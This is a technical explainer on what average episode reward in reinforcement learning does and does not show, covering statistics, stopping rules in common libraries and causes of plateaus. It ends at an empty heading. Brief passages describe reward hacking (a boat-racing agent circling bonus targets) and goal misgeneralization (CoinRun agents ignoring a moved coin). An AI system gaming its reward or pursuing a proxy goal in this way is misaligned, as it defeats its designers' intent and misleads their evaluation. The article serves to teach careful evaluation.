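# Does Average Episode Reward Show That a Reinforcement-Learning Agent Has Learned the Intended Goal?

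## What average episode reward measures and what it is taken to show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. When the task has natural endings, such as the end of a game or a robot's fall, engineers split the experience into episodes and add up the reward in each one. Average episode reward is the mean of those totals across episodes. Engineers plot it against training time as a learning curve, and many of them treat an agent as trained once the curve is high and has levelled off.

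Average episode reward estimates a precisely defined quantity, the agent's expected total reward per episode. For some tasks that quantity is all anyone wants to know, but for others the designers must make several further inferences to learn what they meant to find out.

### From one maze to a formula

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments in the field, uses a small maze in which the agent gets a reward of 1 on the step that reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. The state is the agent's current situation, here the square it stands on. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. For a maze, this can be a table with one entry per square, while for larger tasks it is usually a neural network. An episode runs from the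 start square to the goal.

The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Without discounting, every agent that reaches the goal has a return of 1, whether it took 15 steps or 900. To give faster agents a higher return, designers multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps has a return of roughly 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps has a return below 0.14.

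Returns vary from episode to episode, because the policy may choose partly at random and the environment may respond at random. Theory therefore works with the expected return of a policy π:

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·R_T ]

R₁ is the reward after the first action, T is the number of steps in the episode, and E is the average over everything random, including the starting state. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted sum. Nobody observes J(π) directly. What an engineer has is the returns G₁ to Gₙ of n actual episodes, and the average episode reward is their mean:

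Ĵ = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

If the n episodes are independent and all come from one fixed policy, this mean is an unbiased estimate of J(π), and its typical error is the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard reinforcement-learning textbook, illustrates the method with blackjack, where each game is an episode and gives a reward of +1, −1 or 0. The standard deviation of these returns is close to 1, so the typical error after 100 games is about 0.1, which is enough to hide the difference between a decent player and a poor one. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 games.

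The logged average can differ from J(π) for two reasons. First, engineers often average the most recent training episodes. Training changes the policy between those episodes, so the mean mixes several policies, and it also reflects any random actions the agent took to explore. Separate evaluation episodes with the policy frozen avoid both problems. Second, Patterson and colleagues point out that many algorithms discount rewards internally even when the task has no discounting. They treat such a discount as a setting of the algorithm and hold that performance should then be measured by the undiscounted return. The curve can therefore show a different sum from the discounted one the agent is maximising.

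### Four claims behind one curve

Suppose the curve has climbed and then stayed level for a long time at a value that looks high. Somebody who concludes that the agent has learned its task is making four claims at once:

1. The figure is accurate: the average is close to the policy's expected return.
2. The search is finished: training has found about the best return available.
3. The reward ranks behaviour as intended: a policy with a higher return does the task better.
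4. The learned goal holds elsewhere: the policy would pursue the same goal if conditions changed.

An engineer can measure a fixed policy's average episode reward accurately by running enough episodes in the training environment and estimating the error. The result describes only that policy. To measure how well the algorithm works, the engineer has to repeat the whole training run with different seeds (the numbers that fix each run's randomness), because runs that differ only in their seed can produce different policies.

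To tell whether the search is finished, we need to compare the curve with the highest possible return. In the maze, we can work this out by counting the squares on the shortest route. For most tasks the highest possible return is unknown, and the curve can level off well below it. Suppose the agent in the maze has found a detour of 40 steps, which earns a return of about 0.68, and now takes it every time. A doorway next to the start would shorten the journey to 15 steps, but the agent never tries it, so the curve stays at about 0.68 however long the program runs.

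In theory, a lack of improvement can prove that a policy is optimal. *Monte Carlo Methods* describes a procedure that alternates between estimating the value of every action in every state and switching to the actions with the highest estimates. It stops improving the policy only when the policy is optimal. The proof assumes that the estimates are exact and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the chapter calls the assumptions behind the guarantee unlikely. Without them, the engineer needs outside evidence of whether the policy is optimal, such as a known optimum, a better score from another seed or algorithm, or the score of a competent human.

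More of the same data cannot show whether the reward ranks behaviour as intended. J(π) is calculated from the reward, so anything the reward leaves out is also missing from J(π) and from every estimate of it, however precise. In the maze, a designer who wanted the agent to reach the goal without bumping into walls would learn about bumps from the return only to the extent that they slow the agent down. The evidence has to come from an outcome measure, which is a measure of the intended goal that is computed separately from the reward and never shown to the agent in training.

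The reward curve also does not establish that the agent would pursue the same goal in other environments. J(π) is an expectation over the starting states and random events of one environment. If the goal square was always in the top right corner during training, a policy that heads for the goal and a policy that heads for the corner earn the same return in every episode. More episodes of the same kind would not distinguish the two policies, but an episode with the goal in another corner might.

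### Where the return is the task

Return is still a good measure in some tasks, because the reward is what people care about. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was 0 until the last move of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The expected return under this reward equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If the intended goal is to win games, a higher expected return means better play by definition, and researchers don't need a separate outcome measure to confirm it.

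Even when the reward matches the intended goal, the meaning of its average depends on whom the agent plays. AlphaZero trained against itself, and one side's +1 was always the other side's −1, so its average reward over both sides stayed at zero however strong it became. Measuring its progress requires the average return against fixed opponents.

Sutton's reward hypothesis would extend the board-game case to all goals. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If that is right, then for any goal there is some reward under which return ranks behaviour correctly, but the designer may not have written that reward.

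Silver and colleagues defend a separate thesis and warn against confusing the two. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, for example, would have to acquire perception, memory, motor control and some social skill. They add that many different rewards would probably produce much the same abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies that a single number is not sufficient as a reward. If Silver and colleagues are right, however, skilful behaviour is weak evidence that the designers chose the right reward, since the wrong one would probably have made the agent skilful too.

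### Tasks that no reward of the usual kind expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that a precise counterpart of the reward hypothesis is false. A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). The paper separates the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. A task can be stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each of these types, there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward captures.

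One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. The two acceptable policies use action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. The other two policies repeat one action in both states and are unacceptable. To see why no reward works, suppose the agent passes through the two states in turn whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted reward it collects in the first state from actions 1 and 2 respectively, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same totals for the second state. The acceptable policies have returns x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones have returns x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, so whatever rewards the designer picks, the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

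Whether an action is good in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, and a Markov reward cannot express that dependence. The paper's inexpressible tasks also include "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which sounds like something a person might ask for.

The theorem should worry someone reading a learning curve somewhat less than it suggests at first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a Markov reward can express exactly those preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms of expected-utility theory and one more. Under this fifth axiom, putting the same experience before two possible futures may scale the strength of the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but may not reverse the preference. The two-state task breaks this axiom because the right second action depends on the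 first. Bowling and colleagues note that later work repairs the example by adding to the state. If the state records what the agent did before, an ordinary reward can refer to it.

Other goals are harder to express as a reward. For example, a designer may want a taxi to be as punctual as possible while its expected number of accidents stays under a fixed limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form, which maximise one quantity under a constraint on another, can violate two of the classical axioms, and they conclude that such goals do not always fit their notion of a goal. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate instead reject the hypothesis, arguing that no single Markov reward can express certain natural tasks: those with several objectives, those that call for risk aversion, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three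 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes the hypothesis among the assumptions the field should relax. Much of this disagreement is about which preferences count as goals. The taxi's designer does not need to resolve it. If the limit on accidents is a real requirement, she should measure accidents separately and not rely on one average to rank her taxis.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible by a reward in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A reward that is correct for the training environment may therefore rank policies wrongly in another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a correct reward for a finite environment whenever one exists. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a formal statement of the task, such as a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer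 who already had that list would have little need to train an agent to find one.

In practice, the more common problem is that a suitable reward exists but the designers wrote a different one, or that they wrote a suitable one but the agent learned something else from it. Reward hacking means getting high training reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to hit the same bonus targets and never finished the race. When this happens, the reward does not rank behaviour as intended, even if the average is accurate and no policy could score higher.

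Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the end still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, and it invalidates the claim that the agent still pursues the intended goal outside its training conditions.

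## Choosing a stopping rule: reward thresholds, plateaus and episode-length targets

A stopping rule is a condition on the logged figures for ending training or considering the agent trained. Common software offers rules that are met when the average reward reaches a fixed number or stops rising, or when episodes last a set number of steps. These rules concern the first two of the four claims, that the figure is accurate and that the search is finished. They don't test whether the reward ranks behaviour as intended or whether the learned goal holds outside the training conditions. Even for accuracy, the usual settings provide weaker evidence than most users probably assume.

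### What a threshold of 475 means in CartPole

In CartPole, a standard beginner's task, the agent pushes a cart left or right at every step to balance a pole hinged on it. The *Cart Pole* documentation in Gymnasium, a library of standard training environments, specifies a reward of +1 for every step, including the last. An episode terminates when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A time limit truncates it at 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500. The registered reward threshold is 475. An older version of the task has a limit of 200 steps and a threshold of 195.

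The reward threshold is only a number stored with the environment, and Gymnasium's documentation for CartPole does not specify how many episodes the average must cover. Many people use 100, following OpenAI's Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced. Gym counted the older version of CartPole as solved when the average reward reached 195 over 100 consecutive episodes.

An average of 475 is a poor measure of how often the agent fails. An agent that fails one episode in ten, always at step 250, averages exactly 475 and passes. If the failures happen within the first ten steps, the agent can fail only about one episode in twenty and still pass. An agent that drops the pole at step 480 every time averages 480, so it passes without ever completing an episode.

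Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same task, which is −1 on the step that terminates the episode and 0 on every other step. The registered threshold is then 0. Under this reward, the undiscounted average is the negative of the failure rate, so an agent reaches the threshold only if it has no failures in the evaluated episodes. The agent that always drops the pole at step 480 gets −1, the lowest possible score. Anyone who cares about failures should therefore count them, whichever reward the agent trains on.

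### How Stable-Baselines3 applies a threshold

Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, implements stopping rules as callbacks, which are pieces of code that run at set moments in training. Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* describes one of them, EvalCallback, which periodically tests the agent in a separate copy of the environment. By default, each test runs five episodes with the policy's random choice of actions turned off. EvalCallback then saves the agent if its mean return is higher than in every earlier test.

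Stable-Baselines3's StopTrainingOnRewardThreshold rule runs whenever there is a new best mean reward, and ends training if that mean is at or above the threshold. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.callbacks* describes the threshold as the "minimum expected reward per episode", but the rule compares it with the best mean so far, taken over five episodes by default. When the rule ends training, the engineer knows that the mean of one small sample reached the threshold, but the policy's expected return may be lower.

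The interval between evaluations is also easy to get wrong. By default, the callback evaluates the agent once every 10,000 calls. With eight copies of the environment running in parallel, each call covers eight steps, so evaluations come every 80,000 steps unless the engineer divides the setting by eight.

### Stopping when the average no longer improves

A threshold requires someone to know what a good score is. When nobody does, engineers often wait for a plateau, a stretch of training in which average episode reward does not improve by more than a stated amount. One common way to make this exact uses a moving average. If Gₜ is the return of episode t, the moving average over the last w episodes is

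Mₜ = (Gₜ₋w₊₁ + … + Gₜ) / w

The reward has converged at episode t if Mₛ stays within ε of Mₜ for each of the next k episodes s. The engineer chooses w, ε and k, and this choice can determine whether the reward counts as converged. Suppose the average is rising by 0.5 every 100 episodes. With ε = 5 and k = 500, it counts as converged because it rises by only 2.5 over 500 episodes, although another 10,000 episodes at the same rate would add 50. The definition also doesn't depend on how high the average is, so an agent that has never earned any reward satisfies it.

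Stable-Baselines3's plateau rule, StopTrainingOnNoModelImprovement, counts evaluations instead of episodes and has no ε. Its min_evals setting is the number of evaluations that must pass before counting starts, and max_no_improvement_evals is the number of consecutive evaluations allowed without a new best mean. The example in the Stable-Baselines3 guide sets these to 5 and 3.

Training stops earliest when the best mean comes in the first five evaluations and no later one exceeds it. The sixth evaluation is the first that counts, and it raises the tally of evaluations without improvement to 1. The tally reaches 3 at the eighth evaluation, but Stable-Baselines3 stops training only when the tally is greater than 3, which happens at the ninth. The example evaluates every 1,000 steps, so training could end after 9,000. In general, if min_evals is at least 1, the earliest stop comes at evaluation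 min_evals + max_no_improvement_evals + 1. With the default min_evals of 0, it comes at evaluation max_no_improvement_evals + 2, because the first evaluation always sets a new best and leaves the tally at zero.

A new best resets the tally to zero, however small the improvement, so an average that rises by a hundredth of a point at each evaluation will keep training going indefinitely. A lucky early evaluation can end training too early, because it sets a record that a better policy may not beat for some time. If the policy does not change at all and the nine evaluations differ only by chance, without ties, the highest is equally likely to be any of them. With probability 5/9 it falls among the first five, and training stops at the ninth. If the policy is improving, but slowly compared with the noise, the probability is only slightly lower, so the rule stops many runs that are still learning.

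The guide recommends the rule for cases where "you know that the learning curves are somehow well-behaved", so that many evaluations without improvement mean that learning has "probably stabilized". An engineer may know this if she has trained similar agents on the same task, but usually not if the task is new. In the maze, for example, an agent that has not yet found the goal scores 0 at every evaluation, and the rule would end training at the ninth, perhaps shortly before the first success. When the rule ends training, it shows that the last few evaluations did not beat the record, but the scores may have stopped improving for some reason other than the agent having finished learning.

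### Episode-length targets in MATLAB

MathWorks' Reinforcement Learning Toolbox, an add-on to the engineering software MATLAB, offers stopping rules based on reward and on episode length. The documentation page *rlMultiAgentTrainingOptions* (September 2026) defines the two main ones. AverageReward stops training when the running average reward over recent episodes equals or exceeds a chosen value. AverageSteps does the same with the running average number of steps per episode. Another rule, EpisodeReward, stops training after a single episode with a high enough reward.

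MathWorks' *rlTrainingOptions*, as it stood in April 2024, gave AverageSteps as the default stopping criterion for ordinary training of one agent. Training stopped when the average over five episodes reached 500 steps. A separate setting cut every episode off at 500 steps, so the average could reach 500 only if all five episodes ran to the time limit. In CartPole, an agent does this by keeping the pole balanced, but in a task where the episode ends when the agent succeeds, such as the maze, it means five failures in a row, and an untrained agent could meet the condition almost at once.

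The default stopping rule varies within the toolbox. For training by evolution strategies, which breed and select a population of policies, MathWorks' *rlEvolutionStrategyTrainingOptions* defaulted to AverageReward with a value of 500 in July 2026 and did not offer AverageSteps. Defaults can also change between releases. The quickest way to see which rule an installation will apply is to display the options object in MATLAB, which prints every setting.

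Users can mistake which quantity a stopping rule uses, as in *Reinforcement learning agent stops training unexpectedly?*, a question on MathWorks' user forum, MATLAB Central. The user had set a maximum of 500 episodes and believed that training would end at an average reward of 500. It ended at episode 199 with an average reward of 143.9 and a message that all agents had reached the stopping criterion. The reply was that the criterion seemed to be an average of 500 steps per episode, so the software had applied its rule correctly.

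The meaning of a length target also depends on the time limit. If the engineer raises the limit to 1,000 steps and leaves the target at 500, two episodes of 1,000 steps and three of 167 average just over 500 and meet the target. If she lowers the limit to 200, no episode can reach the target, and training runs until the maximum number of episodes. The rule doesn't use reward in either case. It is a sensible test only when longer episodes are better, and even then an agent may find ways to prolong an episode without doing the task.

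### How many episodes an evaluation needs

A CartPole agent that scores 500 in 80% of its episodes and 250 in the rest has an expected return of 450, clearly below the threshold. In a five-episode evaluation, a single score of 250 lowers the mean to 450, so the agent passes only if it scores 500 in all five episodes. It has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of doing so, and its measured mean is then exactly 500.

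A one-in-three chance of passing an evaluation is already too high, and the agent is evaluated many times during training. If the policy stays this good for ten independent evaluations, the probability that at least one gives a result of 500 is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or 0.98. A rule that stops at the first success will therefore almost certainly accept this agent. The table shows what happens with longer evaluations.

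| Episodes per evaluation | Chance that one evaluation reaches 475 | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 21% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

The old convention of 100 episodes thus has a good statistical basis if the engineer applies it only once or a few times. But people usually apply it to a rolling window that they check after every episode. If the agent stays at 450 for 10,000 training episodes, there are 100 non-overlapping windows, and the chance that at least one passes is above 40%. The thousands of overlapping windows raise that chance further.

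A few successful episodes also leave a high failure rate possible. An agent that fails 45% of the time would succeed in five out of five episodes with probability 0.05, so at the usual 95% confidence level five successes rule out only failure rates above 45%. With 100 successes out of 100, the bound is about 3%. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the engineer needs 299 successes in a row.

Running a long evaluation every few thousand steps takes a lot of compute. A reasonable compromise is to wait until the five-episode average reaches the threshold, then freeze the policy and run 100 new episodes. The agent with 20% failures passes this second test with probability 0.006, while an agent that fails 5% of its episodes at step 250, and so averages 487.5, passes with probability 0.99. An agent whose expected return is exactly 475 still passes slightly more than half the time. If that matters,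 the engineer can require the lower end of a confidence interval, rather than the mean, to clear the threshold.

The choice of summary statistic also matters. MathWorks' *Specify Training Options in Reinforcement Learning Designer* explains that MATLAB's graphical training app can judge a batch of evaluation episodes by its mean, median, maximum or minimum reward. The default batch has three episodes. Our agent with 20% failures reaches a maximum of 500 in 99% of such batches and a minimum of 500 in 51%. Where a single failure is serious, the minimum or a count of failures is more informative.

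By default, the same app resets the random seed to 1 before each batch. If the environment draws its starting states from that seed, every batch uses the same three starting states. This makes evaluations at different stages of training easier to compare, since a change in the score cannot come from luckier starting positions. But an unchanged policy may also get the same score each time, so ten batches can provide little more information than one. The final test should use seeds that played no part in the decision to stop.

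### Why the training average can mislead

So far we have assumed separate evaluation episodes with a frozen policy. Many stopping rules, including MATLAB's AverageReward and AverageSteps, instead use the training episodes, because this requires no extra episodes.

Random exploration can make the training average lower than the agent would earn without it. Suppose a task has two actions and requires 20 correct moves, and one wrong move ends the episode. The agent has learned the right move at every step but picks at random 5% of the time. Half of those random picks are wrong, so the agent makes a wrong move with probability 0.025 at each step and completes only 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, of its training episodes. With exploration switched off, it would complete all of them. A stopping rule based on the training average could keep this agent training long after it had learned the task.

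The error can also go the other way. Some algorithms train a policy that is random by design, and turning the randomness off produces a different policy that may do worse. For instance, an agent that cannot tell two corridors apart may escape if it turns at random but get stuck if it always turns left. The evaluation should use the version of the policy that will be deployed.

A rolling average also lags behind the current policy because its window includes episodes from older policies. If returns rise by one point per episode, the average over the last 100 episodes is about 50 points below the current policy's return. After a collapse, the average overstates the agent's performance. If 95 episodes scored 500 and the next five scored 10, the average is 475.5, which still passes CartPole's threshold even though the current policy may be useless.

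Parallel environments introduce another bias, toward episodes that finish early. Suppose an engineer runs 100 copies of CartPole with the agent that fails 20% of the time, and averages the first 20 episodes to finish. About 20 copies fail at step 250 while the others are still running, so the average is near 250 instead of 450. In the maze, the same bias makes the agent look better than it is, because the short episodes are the successful ones. The usual remedy is to fix in advance how many episodes each copy contributes and wait for all of them to finish.

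### Choosing the best checkpoint

MathWorks' *Train Reinforcement Learning Agents* warns that the final agent may not have the highest reward reached during training, because exploration continues throughout, and recommends saving candidate agents along the way. Stable-Baselines3's EvalCallback can do this automatically by saving a copy of the agent each time its mean evaluation reward reaches a new high.

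However, the best checkpoint's score is biased upwards. It is the maximum of many noisy scores, so it tends to reflect luck as well as skill. The CartPole agent with an expected return of 450 will probably have a recorded score of 500. The engineer can remove the bias by testing the saved agent again on new episodes and reporting only the new score.

Stable-Baselines3 saves a new checkpoint only if its mean return is strictly higher than the best so far, which causes a problem when the return has a ceiling. Once an agent has scored the maximum of 500 in all five evaluation episodes of CartPole, no later agent can replace it, even one that never fails. The plateau rule then stops training after four more evaluations, provided the minimum number of evaluations has passed. The engineer can avoid this by saving several candidates and testing each on a larger set of episodes. Picking the winner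 by that second test still introduces some selection bias, so the winner's score should come from a third set.

### Variation between seeds

All these precautions concern one trained policy. Training with another seed may produce a much worse policy, because the seed affects the network's initial weights, the exploration and the situations the agent meets.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, and then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms. Published comparisons at the time often used five runs or fewer, and some papers reported only their best runs.

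In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues used 100 runs per game on 26 Atari games to show that comparisons based on a few runs could easily be wrong. They recommended reporting the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, with a bootstrap confidence interval. To compute the interval, a program draws many samples from the observed runs, with replacement, recalculates the statistic for each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

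The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms because it keeps a few extreme scores from deciding the result. It is less useful to an engineer because it can hide failed runs. Suppose eight seeds of CartPole end with average returns of 500, 500, 500, 495, 490, 480, 120 and 30. The interquartile mean is 491, which looks excellent, but a quarter of the runs failed. The ordinary mean is 389, with a 95% bootstrap interval of about 250 to 495. With so few runs, a list of all eight returns is more useful than either summary.

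Patterson and colleagues, in their guide to experiments, recommend describing the variation between runs as well as the uncertainty about the mean. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks as runs accumulate, even if one run in four keeps failing. They therefore suggest tolerance intervals, which contain a stated share of all runs with a stated confidence. For a simple one-sided interval, if each run has a 10% chance of landing in the worst tenth, the chance that none of n runs does so is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. An engineer who has trained 29 agents can thus be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs would do no worse than the worst of those 29.

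Few teams can afford 29 full training runs of a large agent. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rigorous performance comparisons are often too expensive, and that researchers should also run experiments designed to explain how algorithms behave. Fixing the seed helps an engineer repeat her own run, but it does not replace multiple runs. MathWorks notes that different hardware or software can still change the outcome, because small numerical differences can grow as the agent's actions alter what it experiences next.

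Someone who only wants to deploy one good agent does not need to know how the algorithm performs on average. She can train several agents with different seeds, keep the best and test it on new episodes. The other seeds still help her judge whether the search is finished. If one of them plateaus at a higher reward, the first run had not reached the best achievable reward. Agreement among the seeds is weaker evidence that the search is finished, because every run in the maze could have settled on the same detour.

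## Finding out why the reward curve is flat

Once a curve has gone flat, the engineer has to work out whether the agent has finished learning or has got stuck. There are six common causes:

- The policy already earns the best possible return.
- The policy is at a local optimum. Every small change to it lowers the return, although a very different policy would do better.
- The agent stopped exploring before it found better behaviour.
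- Learning one part of the task is blocking another part.
- The neural network has lost some of its ability to learn.
- The reward has a ceiling that many policies reach, so the agent's behaviour can change without moving the curve.

### A gridworld with a paying pit

In a small enough environment, we can calculate the best policy and identify exactly why the reward curve is flat. Jueng (2026) does this in *Q-Learning Lab* for a 5-by-5 grid from an undergraduate teaching tool. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and the goal is in the bottom-right. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every earlier step. Two cells are walls, and two are pits that end the episode with a reward of −10. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps, so the best undiscounted return is 10 − 7 × 0.1 = 9.3.

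The agent learns by Q-learning. For every state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking a in s and then always taking the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. At each training step, the agent takes a random action with probability 0.3 and the greedy action otherwise.

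Jueng then changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5. In all ten seeds the trained agent walked into a pit, and every training episode ended in one. This looks like reward hacking, and Jueng admits to having read it that way at first. But the goal is still the better destination under the edited reward. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, so the discounted returns are:

Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

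Pit paying R: 0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

With R = 5, the pit is worth about 4.0, so the agent gave up more than a third of the available value. The pit becomes the better destination when R exceeds 7.774, the point at which 0.857375R − 0.28525 equals 6.38005. When Jueng raised the pit reward to 20, the agent again chose the pit in all ten seeds, which was now the right choice under the reward as written.

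| Pit pays | Discounted return, goal | Discounted return, pit | Best destination | Learned destination | Undiscounted return of learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit, 10 of 10 seeds | 4.7 |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit, 10 of 10 seeds | 19.7 |

The undiscounted returns are the pit reward minus 0.3 for the three steps before it. An engineer who knew that the best return on the original grid was 9.3 might set a reward threshold of 9. That threshold would reject the agent with a return of 4.7, which could learn to reach the goal with the same reward if it explored better. It would accept the agent with a return of 19.7, which will keep going to the pit however well it is trained, because the pit gives it the highest return.

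Discounting can also cause a plateau below the best undiscounted return. Without discounting, the pit is better than the goal only if its reward is more than 9.6. If its reward is 8, a perfect Q-learner with γ = 0.95 still goes to the pit, because the discounted return is 6.57 for the pit and 6.38 for the goal. Its undiscounted return then stays at 7.7, although going to the goal would give 9.3. More exploration would not help this agent, but raising γ to 0.99 would make the goal optimal again.

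### How agents get stuck

Random moves seldom lead the agent to the goal instead of the pit with a reward of 5. Suppose the agent has learned the pits' value throughout the grid, so the greedy action in every cell leads towards the nearest pit. Any eight-step route to the goal then needs at least four random moves in particular directions. Each has a probability of 0.3/4 = 0.075, so the probability of making all four is about one in 30,000, and Jueng's runs lasted only 600 episodes. Even if the agent reached the goal once, Q-learning would use the goal's reward to update only the estimate for the last cell before it. The agent would need several more visits before that reward affected the estimate for the starting cell.

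The odds of succeeding by chance fall very quickly as tasks get longer. An agent that must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row will succeed at random about once in a million episodes. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an example of size N in which an agent that only exploits what it already knows takes time proportional to 2ᴺ to learn. It recommends exploration that accounts for what the agent could learn several steps later, which adding random moves to greedy behaviour does not do.

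Algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly can also get stuck when the policy almost always chooses the wrong action. These policies usually use the softmax formula to turn preferences into probabilities. If such a policy has two actions and takes the better one with probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the difference in preference is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so a policy that rarely takes the better action improves very slowly. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, found that standard methods need many updates to leave such a state, which can result from a bad starting policy or from a change in the environment after training has converged.

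A policy can also change a lot without improving. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied PPO, an algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. Each batch gives only a noisy indication of how to improve, so a policy that moves too far on each one jumps around a good solution without settling on it. In a walking task with 512 simulated robot bodies, the success rate of such runs stayed flat while their policy updates remained large.

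Beukman and colleagues tested this explanation by training plateaued agents further with a stronger pull towards earlier policies. The agents started improving again at once and caught up with agents trained that way from the start. So the networks could still learn, and the data were good enough to learn from. In Kinetix, a large set of randomly generated physics tasks, agents trained with the standard configuration stopped improving within ten billion steps, while agents trained with over a million parallel environments kept improving up to a trillion. All these tasks give frequent rewards, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has never found the reward it needs.

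*Agent consistently stops improving at the same point*, a question on the Ray software library's forum, describes a case that may have the same cause. A PPO agent in a spaceship game got stuck at an average reward of about 30, although the user could score 50 by hand. Its gradients (the signals that drive each update) grew enormously once the curve went flat. The user reached a reasonable success rate by cutting the learning rate tenfold when the reward stabilised and adding a bonus of 5 for hitting every target. The smaller learning rate may have helped by shrinking updates that were too large, but because the user made both changes, we can't tell which one mattered.

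An engineer can measure how much the policy is still changing while the reward curve is flat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) does this by counting the states in which the preferred action differs between two consecutive evaluations. A count near zero means that the policy has settled, whether on a good solution or a bad one. A high count could mean that the updates are too large, or that the policy is switching between equally good actions.

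### When learning one part blocks another

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, describe plateaus that arise when one network learns several things at once. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns 1 in situation A, action 2 earns 1 in situation B, and the other choices earn 0. J_A and J_B are the probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation. The network has one parameter for each situation and one that both share, and any change to the shared parameter that helps in one situation hurts in the other. If u_A = J_A(1 − J_A) and u_B = J_B(1 − J_B), then under small updates without noise:

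Rate of change of J_A = 2u_A² − u_A·u_B

Rate of change of J_B = 2u_B² − u_A·u_B

Suppose J_A is 0.1 and J_B is 0.4. Then J_B rises at a rate of 0.094 while J_A falls at a rate of 0.005. Learning situation B is making the agent worse in situation A. Once the agent has nearly mastered B, the updates from B shrink and J_A can recover. The recovery is slow at first because the agent rarely chooses correctly in A, so it rarely gets a reward there to learn from. At J_A = 0.01 and J_B = 0.99, the average reward is 0.5, which is half the attainable reward. It rises about 640 times more slowly there than at J_A = J_B = 0.5, so the curve looks as if learning has finished.

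The effect requires both interference between the parts and training data that depend on the agent's current skill. In the example, it disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own parameters or collected the data with a uniformly random policy. With eight situations, most curves rose in steps, and each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The length of earlier plateaus is therefore a poor guide to how long the current one will last.

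The parts could also be levels of a game, opponents or starting positions. Schaul and colleagues suspect that some plateaus in Atari games have this cause, for example in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the agent must learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them. But they did not test this, and they point out that many complex tasks show no such plateaus.

### When the network loses its ability to learn

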